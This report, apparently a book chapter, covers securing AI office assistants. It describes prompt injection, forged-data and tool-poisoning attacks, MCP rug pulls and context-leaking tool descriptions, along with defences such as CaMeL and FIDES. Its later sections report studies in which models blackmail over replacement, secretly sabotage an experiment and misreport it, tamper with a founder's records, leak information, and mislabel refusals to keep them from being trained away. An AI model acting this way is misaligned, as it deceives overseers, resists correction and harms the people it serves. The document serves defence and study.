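*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) adds that a perfect score may not show which defence stopped the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve. Planning before reading was generally enough to stop those attacks, so only the other 47 combinations tested the labels and policies.

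### What it costs

Costa and colleagues tested agents running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the AgentDojo tasks. An ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of the tasks, while FIDES completed 61% without its policies and 50% with them. The policies stopped every genuine injection against both agents, whereas 152 had succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. But adding the policies to the ordinary agent reduced its completion rate to 42%. Hiding data therefore helped FIDES mainly by letting it complete more tasks under the same policies.

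Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. They also cite results for TypeGuard, which enforces similar policies through a programming language's type system.

| System and tasks | Completed, policies off | Completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES with GPT-4o, all tasks | 61% | 50% |
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, banking | 67% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5, banking | 71% | 37.5% |
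| TypeGuard, Slack | 71% | 38% |

The banking set has only 16 tasks, so the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. But *Kairos* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports similar results across all four sets of tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL let through 0.2 to 0.4% of attacks and completed 37 to 41% of tasks while under attack. Progent, which uses rules to restrict tool calls but does not separate the models, let through 5 to 12% of attacks and completed 58 to 70% of tasks.

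CaMeL's designers and their colleagues reply that the drop in task completion shrinks as models improve. Tests with the policies off support this. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks. It reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing the data. Without policies, FIDES was 24 points behind an ordinary agent with GPT-4o, but only 6 points behind with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model.

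A better planner still can't complete a task that the policy forbids. In the CaMeL reruns, both models finished 18 of 48 banking runs with policies on. With policies off, both finished more runs, and their scores differed. This suggests that the policies limited how many runs the models could finish.

Better rules may therefore help more than better models. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) enforced two policies with the same software. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where the data came from. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under either policy. Garby and colleagues also built a banking agent, RANDORI, that completed 65 to 75% of tasks, depending on the model, with enforcement always on. Its planner can approve a particular use of untrusted data (*endorsement*), but only before the agent reads any of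 that data.

Writing such rules takes work that benchmark scores don't measure. Someone has to decide which fields of an email to trust, who may read each document and which tools need trusted arguments. Costa and colleagues assumed that only an email's sender and recipients could read it, although someone might have shared it more widely. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because the planner writes code to process results it hasn't seen. Developers write these descriptions only once for each tool, but a company's sharing rules change often.

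The extra model calls also use tokens and take time. In FIDES, each query to the isolated model adds a turn, although sending several at once would reduce the overhead. CaMeL can waste a whole run if its policy blocks the last step. To avoid this, Nikolaou and colleagues check the program against some of the rules before any tool runs. If the program fails the check, their software sends the planner a sequence of steps that would break a rule and requests a corrected program.

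### False data without an instruction

The attack that Choi and colleagues call *agent data injection* is a harder test. Part of a stranger's email is forged to look like a separate email from the supplier. The attack involves no command, so there is nothing of that kind to shield a planner from.

Choi and colleagues made this attack work on real products. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, reads a web page as a list of numbered items. The team posted a product review that imitated an entry for a "Read More" button but used the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent trying to read more reviews would then click "Buy Now". The agent asked for confirmation first but didn't specify which button it would click. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the attack because it gives items random identifiers that an attacker can't guess.

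The team also added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against agents using GPT-5.2. Ordinary planted instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time without an added defence, while forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. An input filter that flagged about a third of the planted instructions flagged none of the forgeries.

| Defence | Forged data succeeds |
|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% |
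| CaMeL, no policies | 25.0% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, normal policies | 23.1% |
| CaMeL, strict policies | 0% |

Separating the two models only halved the forgery's success rate, because the forgery causes the quarantined model to return a false value to a sound program. The labels should have caught the remaining attacks, but with normal policies they mostly did not. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug in CaMeL's code, which dropped the mark identifying a value as untrusted when the quarantined model extracted that value from a tool's result. They reported the bug to the CaMeL team.

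The strict setting, which tracks influence more thoroughly, stopped all 108 attacks, so the method can work against forged data. But the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defence. The random tags lowered task completion only slightly, to 83.3%.

A correct label could tell Ana where a price came from, but not whether it is right, because the genuine quote comes from an outsider too. If the software labelled each email with its authenticated sender and had the quarantined model read one email at a time, a forged record would still carry the stranger's address. If the model read all the threads together, as in line 3 of the program above, the price would carry every sender's label, and Ana couldn't tell that it came from the stranger.

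### When the email decides what happens next

Ana's request for a quote and a meeting needs roughly the same steps whatever the emails say, but the steps for "Deal with my morning mail" depend on what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call this second kind of task *data-dependent*. Their example is to read the last three emails and, if one asks for a meeting, create the event.

FIDES can handle this by having the isolated model answer only yes or no. The planner receives that answer and decides whether to continue. If it does, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A malicious email can still cause a false "yes", but a single bit can't carry an instruction. The planner could also offer a short list, such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward the email", and receive only the isolated model's choice. Costa and colleagues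 left these restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most tasks there didn't need them. By their count, 5% of its office tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. AgentDojo's office score is therefore a poor guide to how such a system would handle everyday email. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks, changing plans and outside instructions that the agent should follow.

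CaMeL's planner can instead write a branch for each likely case. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) took this much further with an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Their programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models working without the restriction, which is still a substantial loss. Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, another of CaMeL's designers, co-wrote the paper, and the result is their best answer to the claim that a plan written in advance can't cope with a changing situation.

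Attackers can exploit branches prepared in advance, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent followed its own plan for dismissing cookie notices and clicked through to the attacker's site. If Ana's program had a branch for contacting another supplier whenever Norwick declined the order, a forged refusal would trigger it.

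No set of branches covers a request to do whatever a document says. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could run any tool the file named, and without policies the attacker regained control. In another task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill described in a file. Attacks on RANDORI succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, and in both the attacker had replaced the contents of that file with a false bill. CaMeL's designers had met the same case and placed it outside the attacks they set out to stop, and Garby and colleagues agree. The user told the agent to trust the file, and the file's label can't show that the bill is false. An accounts department has the same problem with a forged invoice, and usually solves it by calling the supplier to check.

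### Leaks through what the program does

An assistant can reveal a secret without sending it. Suppose Ana's assistant proposes a meeting only if Norwick's price is within her budget. The message contains nothing private, but Norwick learns something about her budget by receiving it. FIDES does not prevent an assistant's choice of actions from leaking information, and its guarantee does not cover clues such as timing and message size. Costa and colleagues argue that full protection would prevent an assistant from taking almost any visible action after it had read something private. They point out that web browser security involves a similar compromise.

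CaMeL tracks some of this influence, but Garby and colleagues found two gaps. First, the interpreter marks a variable as secret if a branch that depends on a secret changes it, but not if the program skips that branch, even though the unchanged value reveals the secret just as well. Second, CaMeL retries failed programs from outside the part that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit, so an attacker who can cause enough retries could recover a whole secret. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that features of Python make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

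Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that their extension of CaMeL has the first gap and call for a better interpreter. They reply that the second gap doesn't affect their version because it never retries. RANDORI tests its program on simulated data until it works, and only then runs it on the real accounts. A computer-checked proof shows that its interpreter keeps secrets out of public outputs, except for what someone could infer from a program's failure to finish. The proof still relies on developers to label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

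The guarantee can also fail when one protected agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator used one agent to read the database and another to send messages, and all three ran CaMeL without policies. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator's planner never received it, but its program pasted the summary into the request for the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The team fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately and having the interpreter enforce the split. This stopped every attack in their tests but lowered the completion rate for maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points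 on average.

### Use in products

Microsoft has released example code and a tutorial for FIDES, and CaMeL's code is public, which let other teams test it. Some products already apply narrower rules of the same kind. Considus' Proton Mail connector limits recipients, and Claude's web-reading tool limits web addresses. Each rule tracks where one kind of value came from, which is much easier than labelling everything in the context and probably annoys users less.

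Neither rule would keep a forged price out of Ana's summary. Choi and colleagues attacked Claude in Chrome, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and concluded that current agents do not isolate trusted data from untrusted data.

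## The insider threat and the case for managing an assistant like a privileged employee

Information-flow control works only if the labels correctly identify who may read each document and whose text to trust. But a company's permissions are often out of date, and a trusted colleague can be dishonest. Corporate security departments therefore assume that someone will eventually misuse access the company gave them. They limit what each person can reach, record what people do and prepare to undo the damage. Several governments and large companies now want to manage AI assistants the same way.

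David C argues for this in his December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He says the people responsible for a system should manage prompt injection as a lasting risk, both when designing the system and when operating it. He also wants ordinary software to constrain the model, as CaMeL does, but he expects some attacks to succeed anyway. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which developers learned to prevent only after a decade of breaches.

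The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) has six co-authoring agencies from five countries, including the NCSC and the American agency CISA (2026), which announced it on 1 May. They advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would rule out Ana's assistant. However, their examples of excessive access include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only the user's, which suggests that they would accept a bot with narrower access.

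The NCSC issued further advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the advice calls for records that link each action to a specific system or user, and for a way to "pull the plug" on an agent.

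Ana's company can restore a deleted calendar entry or an old version of a spreadsheet, but it can't take back a contract that a competitor has read. For leaks, this approach depends on limiting access beforehand and noticing a leak before another happens.

### A salary file that everyone could open

Suppose Ben, who works in sales at Ana's company, wants to know what his colleagues earn. Three years ago, someone in human resources saved a salary spreadsheet on an internal site and shared the site with a group called "Everyone except external users". Ben has been able to open the file ever since, but he would have had to find it first. When he asks Copilot what the company pays its engineers, it searches everything he can open, finds the spreadsheet and gives him the salaries.

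Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives a similar example and calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. Copilot leaves Ben's permissions unchanged but makes them much easier to use. A search that might have taken him days of opening folders now takes one question. He doesn't have to know what he is looking for, because he can ask for anything confidential about his department. Microsoft points out that someone who takes over his account can do the same.

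According to Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, Concentric AI found that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 organisation was overshared. Concentric sells data security software, so it benefits from a high figure. Petri lists common causes, including the "Everyone" group and folders shared more widely than the restricted library that contains them.

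The defences against prompt injection don't help here. Ben's request contains no planted instruction, and no outsider wrote anything in the context, so the lethal trifecta is incomplete. A flow-control system that took its list of permitted readers from the file's settings would also let him read the file.

The company has to correct the file's permissions. Microsoft offers a scanner that looks for sites shared with the whole organisation, documents without a sensitivity label, and confidential files open to large groups. The owners of those sites then restrict access, and they have to repeat this periodically because employees keep creating files and sharing links. Microsoft suggests an optional pilot before the main deployment, which would let a company find the worst cases while only a few people have Copilot.

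If the company missed the file, a log could still show that Ben asked about salaries and that Copilot used the spreadsheet to answer. But a payroll manager's question would leave much the same record, so whoever reviews the log has to know Ben's job.

### An invitation from a colleague

Ben also wants to see a redundancy plan that only the directors can open. He invites a director to a meeting and hides an instruction for her assistant in the invitation's description. When she asks the assistant to prepare shared notes for the meeting, it reads the invitation, opens the plan with her permissions and copies the list of affected jobs into the notes. Ben then opens the notes, as any participant can.

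The data never leaves the company, so a filter for outside links, images or recipients has nothing to block. Excluding outside messages from the assistant's context wouldn't help either, since Ben is an employee. A system that treats all internal text as trusted would accept his instruction as readily as the director's.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related attack in which the insider gives the instruction openly. A company has an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. In another example of the confused deputy problem, the agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the employee does not.

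David C passes on a simple remedy from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If several people have written parts of the context, a natural extension is to keep only the permissions they all share:

$$P_{\text{assistant}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{a_1} \cap \dots \cap P_{a_k}$$

Here *P*<sub>user</sub> is the set of things the director may do, and *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>k</sub> are the other authors. Once the assistant has read Ben's invitation, it can open only what he and the director may both open, so it can't open the plan. After reading a stranger's email, it can do almost nothing, because a stranger has no rights in the company's systems. For outside mail, the rule is therefore about as restrictive as Willison's advice to avoid the trifecta.

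The rule also requires the software to identify who wrote the text. In Måløy's attack on Word, a stranger's instructions can end up in an honest colleague's document, and the software would then apply the colleague's permissions to them.

A check on who will receive the data would cause less inconvenience. Under the basic policy in FIDES, data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. Ben can read the meeting notes but not the redundancy plan, so the software would block copying the plan into the notes, even if it treated his invitation as trusted. This works only if the developer counts writing in a shared document as sending data.

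| Control | The salary file | The planted invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for planted instructions | Nothing to detect | May detect it, unless it reads like a normal request |
| Limiting the assistant to the user's permissions | Allows it, since Ben may open the file | Allows it, since the director may open the plan |
| Blocking outside links and recipients | No effect | No effect |
| Checking who may read the result | Allows it if the file's settings are wrong | Blocks it if the check covers shared notes |
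| Scan for overshared files | Finds the file in advance | No effect, since the plan's settings are correct |
| Log of requests, sources and actions | Shows Ben's question and the file used | Shows the invitation, the plan and the notes together |

### An identity for each agent

A log of the second case would be misleading if it recorded only that the director opened the plan and edited the notes. Investigators need to know that her assistant took both actions and what it had just read.

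Microsoft's system for managing accounts, Entra, can now give each agent its own identity. Microsoft advises companies not to share an identity between agents, so that administrators can trace or disable one agent without affecting the rest. Each agent also has a sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose, and a technical owner. Administrators create identities from a template called a blueprint, and disabling the blueprint immediately blocks every agent made from it, which is the sort of emergency shutdown the NCSC wants.

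Agents that work alone use their own permissions. For an assistant working for a user, Microsoft recommends that it act on that user's behalf, so that the user's access rules still apply. Ana's assistant can still open everything she can.

Companies usually ask managers to confirm that employees still need their access. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that this review process doesn't fit agents, which leaves their access unreviewed. It also describes how permissions accumulate. One administrator might approve access to mail, another to personnel files and a third to a tool for sending messages, though nobody approved the combination. Microsoft recommends that sponsors review each agent every six to twelve months, which would catch an agent that nobody uses any more but is too infrequent to catch a data leak soon after it starts.

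The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend narrower, shorter-lived permissions, such as credentials that expire when a job is finished. Ana's assistant could get a permission that lets it create one calendar entry and expires a minute later. Reading is harder to restrict. The assistant has to search Ana's email to find the latest quote, so it needs access to many emails that turn out to be irrelevant. Least privilege will probably limit what a mail assistant can change and send more than what it can read.

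The agencies also recommend *separation of duties*, which accountants use to prevent fraud by having one person request a payment and another approve it. A company could use separate agents for planning, reading and acting. Moderate-stakes actions would need approval from several agents, and high-stakes actions would also need approval from a person. Agents would have no write access to their own activity logs, and a person would have to approve any request to delete those logs, which would have stopped the employee who wanted the firewall logs deleted.

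David C suggests that a company may need to log everything the model receives and produces, including its tool calls. He says failed calls are especially useful because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right. These logs would help against Ben if he has to experiment on the director's assistant. If he practises on his own assistant first, the failures appear under his name. An outsider who practises on a separate subscription leaves no record of those attempts at the company.

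Full logs also create a second copy of the mailbox, which the company has to protect. The agencies warn that agents' logs are long and repetitive, which makes it hard to find what matters.

Official standards for identifying AI agents and controlling their access are unfinished. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST, the American standards institute, asked industry and government how organisations should do both. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the replies and is still inviting comments.

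### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study examined whether a model would misuse its access to a company's email without any attacker telling it to. The idea came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Willison recounts in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic gave the model access to emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

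Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read and send email without approval. Each model had a harmless business goal, and nobody asked it to hurt anyone. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers also ran control experiments to find the cause. The original scenario gave the model two reasons to act: the company was going to replace it, and the company's new direction conflicted with its goal. Blackmail almost disappeared when both were removed, but either one alone was enough to make at least some models do harm. In other scenarios, models leaked company secrets. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' view that such consistency across different developers' models points to "a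 more fundamental risk" from agents built on language models.

The high rates are harder to interpret because Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. A model that identifies a scenario as a test may therefore look safer than it is.

### Why Claude did it, and whether training fixed it

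Anthropic's researchers think a gap in training was largely responsible. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When it had to act in a simulated company, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in fiction might. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

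The team first trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which an assistant refused to do harm. This only reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests, including one for blackmail. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well, although the conversations were nothing like the tests.

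Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only products that Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. Fixed tests of prompt injection have a similar problem.

Anthropic later found direct evidence that recognising the test also affected the results. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below the 2025 rates, so most of the improvement was probably real, at least for this scenario.

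*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for other kinds of misconduct in newer models. Three of its scenarios involved the sort of access an office assistant might have.

In the first, an AI company's research agent had to run an experiment it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro read in the team's messages that the decision was final, then secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would run but have no effect. It reported a successful run and admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions.

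In the second, a founder who was closing his company had paid himself $35,000. He asked the agent on his laptop to tidy the company's records, including the line that showed the payment. GPT-5.5 removed the line in one run, though it later refused to rewrite the board minutes. In another run, it warned the company's investors after the founder had told it to stop.

In the third, Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant at a simulated Anthropic, found evidence that the company was misreporting a safety result. It complained to its managers, who told it to drop the matter. It then tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. So the model gave the evidence to a junior employee, told her which outside channels a human could use and helped her write a post for researchers at other companies.

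The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which each model did something harmful. A leak counts only if the model tried to disclose the information itself, so coaching the employee would not count.

| Model | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Tampered with the founder's records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
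| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 17 | 0 |

With only 20 runs, a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence. The study also predates the newest models that PromptArmor tested for prompt injection. The middle column is probably the most worrying for a company with dishonest staff, because in that scenario the model helped an insider conceal what he had done rather than pursuing a goal of its own. Several models helped him almost every time.

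### Are the scenarios too contrived?

The obvious objection to these studies is that the researchers built situations in which harm was the easiest choice. A mailbox doesn't usually contain news of the assistant's replacement next to evidence of an affair. Fortune reports that Anthropic itself emphasised how the 2025 tests limited the models' options, and that the models would normally refuse harmful requests. The later study has a similar weakness, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and adjusted some of them against particular models. They therefore warn readers not to rank models by the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the situation might be a test.

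The researchers reply that they are looking for early warnings. Once developers have a concrete example of an agent altering records or hiding a change, they can test for that behavior and build safeguards before giving agents more authority. The researchers also cite a real incident in which an agent with broad permissions published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. They say the agent was trying to make him reverse his decision.

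The studies are good evidence that models can do these things but poor evidence of how often they will, so nobody can use the 96% figure to estimate the chance that Ana's assistant will blackmail her. Her company doesn't need that estimate to decide whether to let the assistant email strangers without approval, because a limit that stops an attacker's message would also stop the model's own. In the whistleblowing scenario, the block on outside email worked, and the only route left to the model was through a person.

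The threat from a model and a person in combination is easy to overlook. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared a safety analysis of a scheming AI, written as a research exercise, with British government advice on human insiders. The analysis omitted the possibilities that an AI might influence employees, make a dishonest one more skilled or give an outsider access.

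### How far the comparison with an employee goes

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the American government extend its insider programmes to AI models. Official definitions of an insider require only authorised access and harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", not bad intentions. A model can meet both conditions, but many of the rules refer to "a person" and so may not cover it. The memo recommends testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and adding controls that hold even if it evades the tests and monitoring.

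The comparison is useful to an ordinary company mainly because its security department already knows how to restrict an account, keep a log and require a second signature. In some ways, a model is easier to manage than an employee. The company can test it in the same situation a thousand times before giving it access, record everything it reads and shut it off in seconds.

Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That seems wrong for at least three reasons, and each affects which controls will work.

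The first is speed. An employee who wants to steal a thousand documents has to find and copy them, and someone may notice before they finish. *Who Governs the Machine?* points out that an agent can do this far faster than any human insider. The NCSC warned in May that agents may act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. A limit that applies immediately is therefore much more useful than a log that someone reads later. For example, software could pause Ana's assistant if it opened hundreds of messages for one request.

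Copies of a model share its flaws. Requiring a second employee to approve payments makes fraud harder because one employee's dishonesty doesn't mean the other is dishonest too. But if the agent that proposes an action and the agent that approves it run on the same model, one misleading email may fool both. They may also share an objection to the task.

Lynch and colleagues found evidence of this when they asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model, a Claude, had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, it gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its answers. When it was told that the other label would be used this way instead, it gave the wrong label in only 3.3%. Under the first condition, GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of cases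 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%.

The researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to judge correct, so other models might do just as badly on cases chosen to match their own leanings. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the error rate for every Claude model tested, though several then often declined to answer. To separate duties, a company would do better to have a different developer's model check the work. When the stakes are high, ordinary software or a person would be preferable.

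Finally, punishment doesn't deter a model as it deters people. Ben may leave the redundancy plan alone because he could lose his job or go to court. A company can only replace its assistant or ask the developer to retrain it, and in Anthropic's experiment the prospect of replacement helped lead to blackmail. The NCSC therefore wants a human to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it gets, as DIGIT reports. That person can be deterred, so they have a reason to ask whether the assistant needs to read the whole mailbox.

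## When the tool is malicious or its supplier is breached

Whoever is responsible for an assistant's access also has to ask who made its tools, because most defences assume the tools can be trusted. CaMeL, for example, can check who will receive an email before it calls the mail tool, but it can't control what the tool's code then does with the email. The four views on security differ more on malicious tools than on malicious emails.

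### What a tool adds to the context

Norwick quotes prices in euros, so Ana adds a currency converter that a stranger has published online. Her assistant would probably connect to it through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for linking models to tools and data. The converter's maker supplies a program called an MCP server, which can run on the maker's computer or on Ana's. If it runs on hers, it has her permissions.

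When the assistant connects, it requests a list of the server's tools. Under the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters, which can also have descriptions. A weather tool might have a parameter called "location", described as a city name or zip code. The assistant's software puts all of this into the model's context, then adds the result of each call.

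The converter's maker can therefore put text in front of the model even when Ana has no currency to convert. The maker also receives whatever the model writes in the parameters.

A server can label its tools, for instance as read-only or destructive, and an assistant can use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. But in a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers point out that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files with it anyway. They advise developers to use network controls or sandboxes for anything that needs a guarantee. They also report that most assistants trust a server simply because the user installed it.

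### Instructions in a description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) coined the term *tool poisoning* for an attack in which a tool's description contains instructions for the model. This is indirect prompt injection through the tool list instead of an email. The attacker's text doesn't have to turn up in a search, because the assistant loads the descriptions anyway.

The company tried this on Cursor, a programming agent, in April 2025. Its malicious tool added two numbers, but it also had a spare text parameter, and its description included instructions for the model to put the contents of private files there. Cursor read the user's SSH keys and a file that often holds passwords for other servers, and passed both to the tool. Cursor first asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog left out most of the input, including the keys. The November 2025 version of the Model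 Context Protocol specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but this is little help if the screen doesn't show what the call contains.

In another of the company's experiments, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted mail tool and to their malicious adding tool, whose description contained a false rule about how the mail tool worked. Cursor sent every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. The adding tool never had to run, so a log of tool calls would list only the mail tool. Ana's converter could redirect her message to Norwick in the same way.

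A company that sells security for AI agents ran these demonstrations on one product and reported no success rates. Current models may well refuse instructions as blunt as the ones it used. But part of the problem lies outside the model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds weaknesses in the protocol, particularly in the client, which is the assistant's own software. The client decides what the user sees before approving a call.

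### A tool that changes after approval

A server can change a tool's description after a user has read it and installed the tool, so even a careful user can end up with a malicious tool. Invariant Labs calls this a *rug pull*. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server should notify the assistant when its list of tools changes, but a malicious server can omit the notice.

The best-known real case involved a change to a tool's code. Postmark is a service that businesses use to send email. In 2025 a developer copied code from Postmark's MCP project and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. The next version added a line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue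 Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, listed the package as malicious nine days later. Postmark says it was not involved.

Koi estimated that the package was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. Koi based this on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth of them were in active use. But ThaiCERT reports about 1,643 downloads in all before the package disappeared from npm, so Koi's estimate is probably much too high. Deleting the package from npm did not protect people who had already installed it.

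The theft did not depend on the language model, which called the tool with the right recipient and the right text. The tool's code added the extra address afterwards. If Ana had used this package, she would have approved a message that looked correct. A firewall that let the tool contact only Postmark would not have stopped the theft either, because the copy left as an ordinary email through Postmark's service. A limit on recipients in the mail service could have stopped it, and the company's mail logs would show the extra address.

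### A tool that asks for more than it needs

Normally, a tool's server can't see the user's conversation with the assistant. Ana's converter, for example, should receive only an amount and two currencies. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording of a tool's name and description could make a model choose the tool and then copy its context into the parameters. The descriptions presented the tool as a standard step in many tasks and the extra information as necessary for a reliable result. Unlike Invariant Labs' examples, they did not openly instruct the model to hand anything over.

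The attacker in this study publishes a tool on a public platform, and the victim installs it. The attacker knows which agent the victim uses and can run a copy of it, but doesn't know the victim's requests or other tools, or the model behind the agent. The team used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write tool descriptions. The model earned a higher score when a test agent chose the tool and passed it more of the context. The team trained the model on 800 simulated users and tested the results on 200 others, whose requests and tools were different.

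The table shows how often agents chose the malicious tool when the attacker was trying to obtain the user's request, the earlier conversation or the list of installed tools. The team trained the attack against the model in the first row.

| Model behind the agent | Request | Conversation | List of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 82% | 77% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 71% | 70% | 60% |
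| GPT-OSS-20B | 63% | 66% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 85% |

To measure how much an agent gave away, Jia and colleagues compared the text it passed to the tool, *A*, with the real context, *C*:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(A,C)}{\max(|A|,|C|)}$$

Lev measures how similar two texts are, based on the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. An exact copy scores 1. Agents that chose the tool usually gave it almost everything, with average scores between 0.91 and 1.00 for requests and between 0.71 and 0.96 for conversations.

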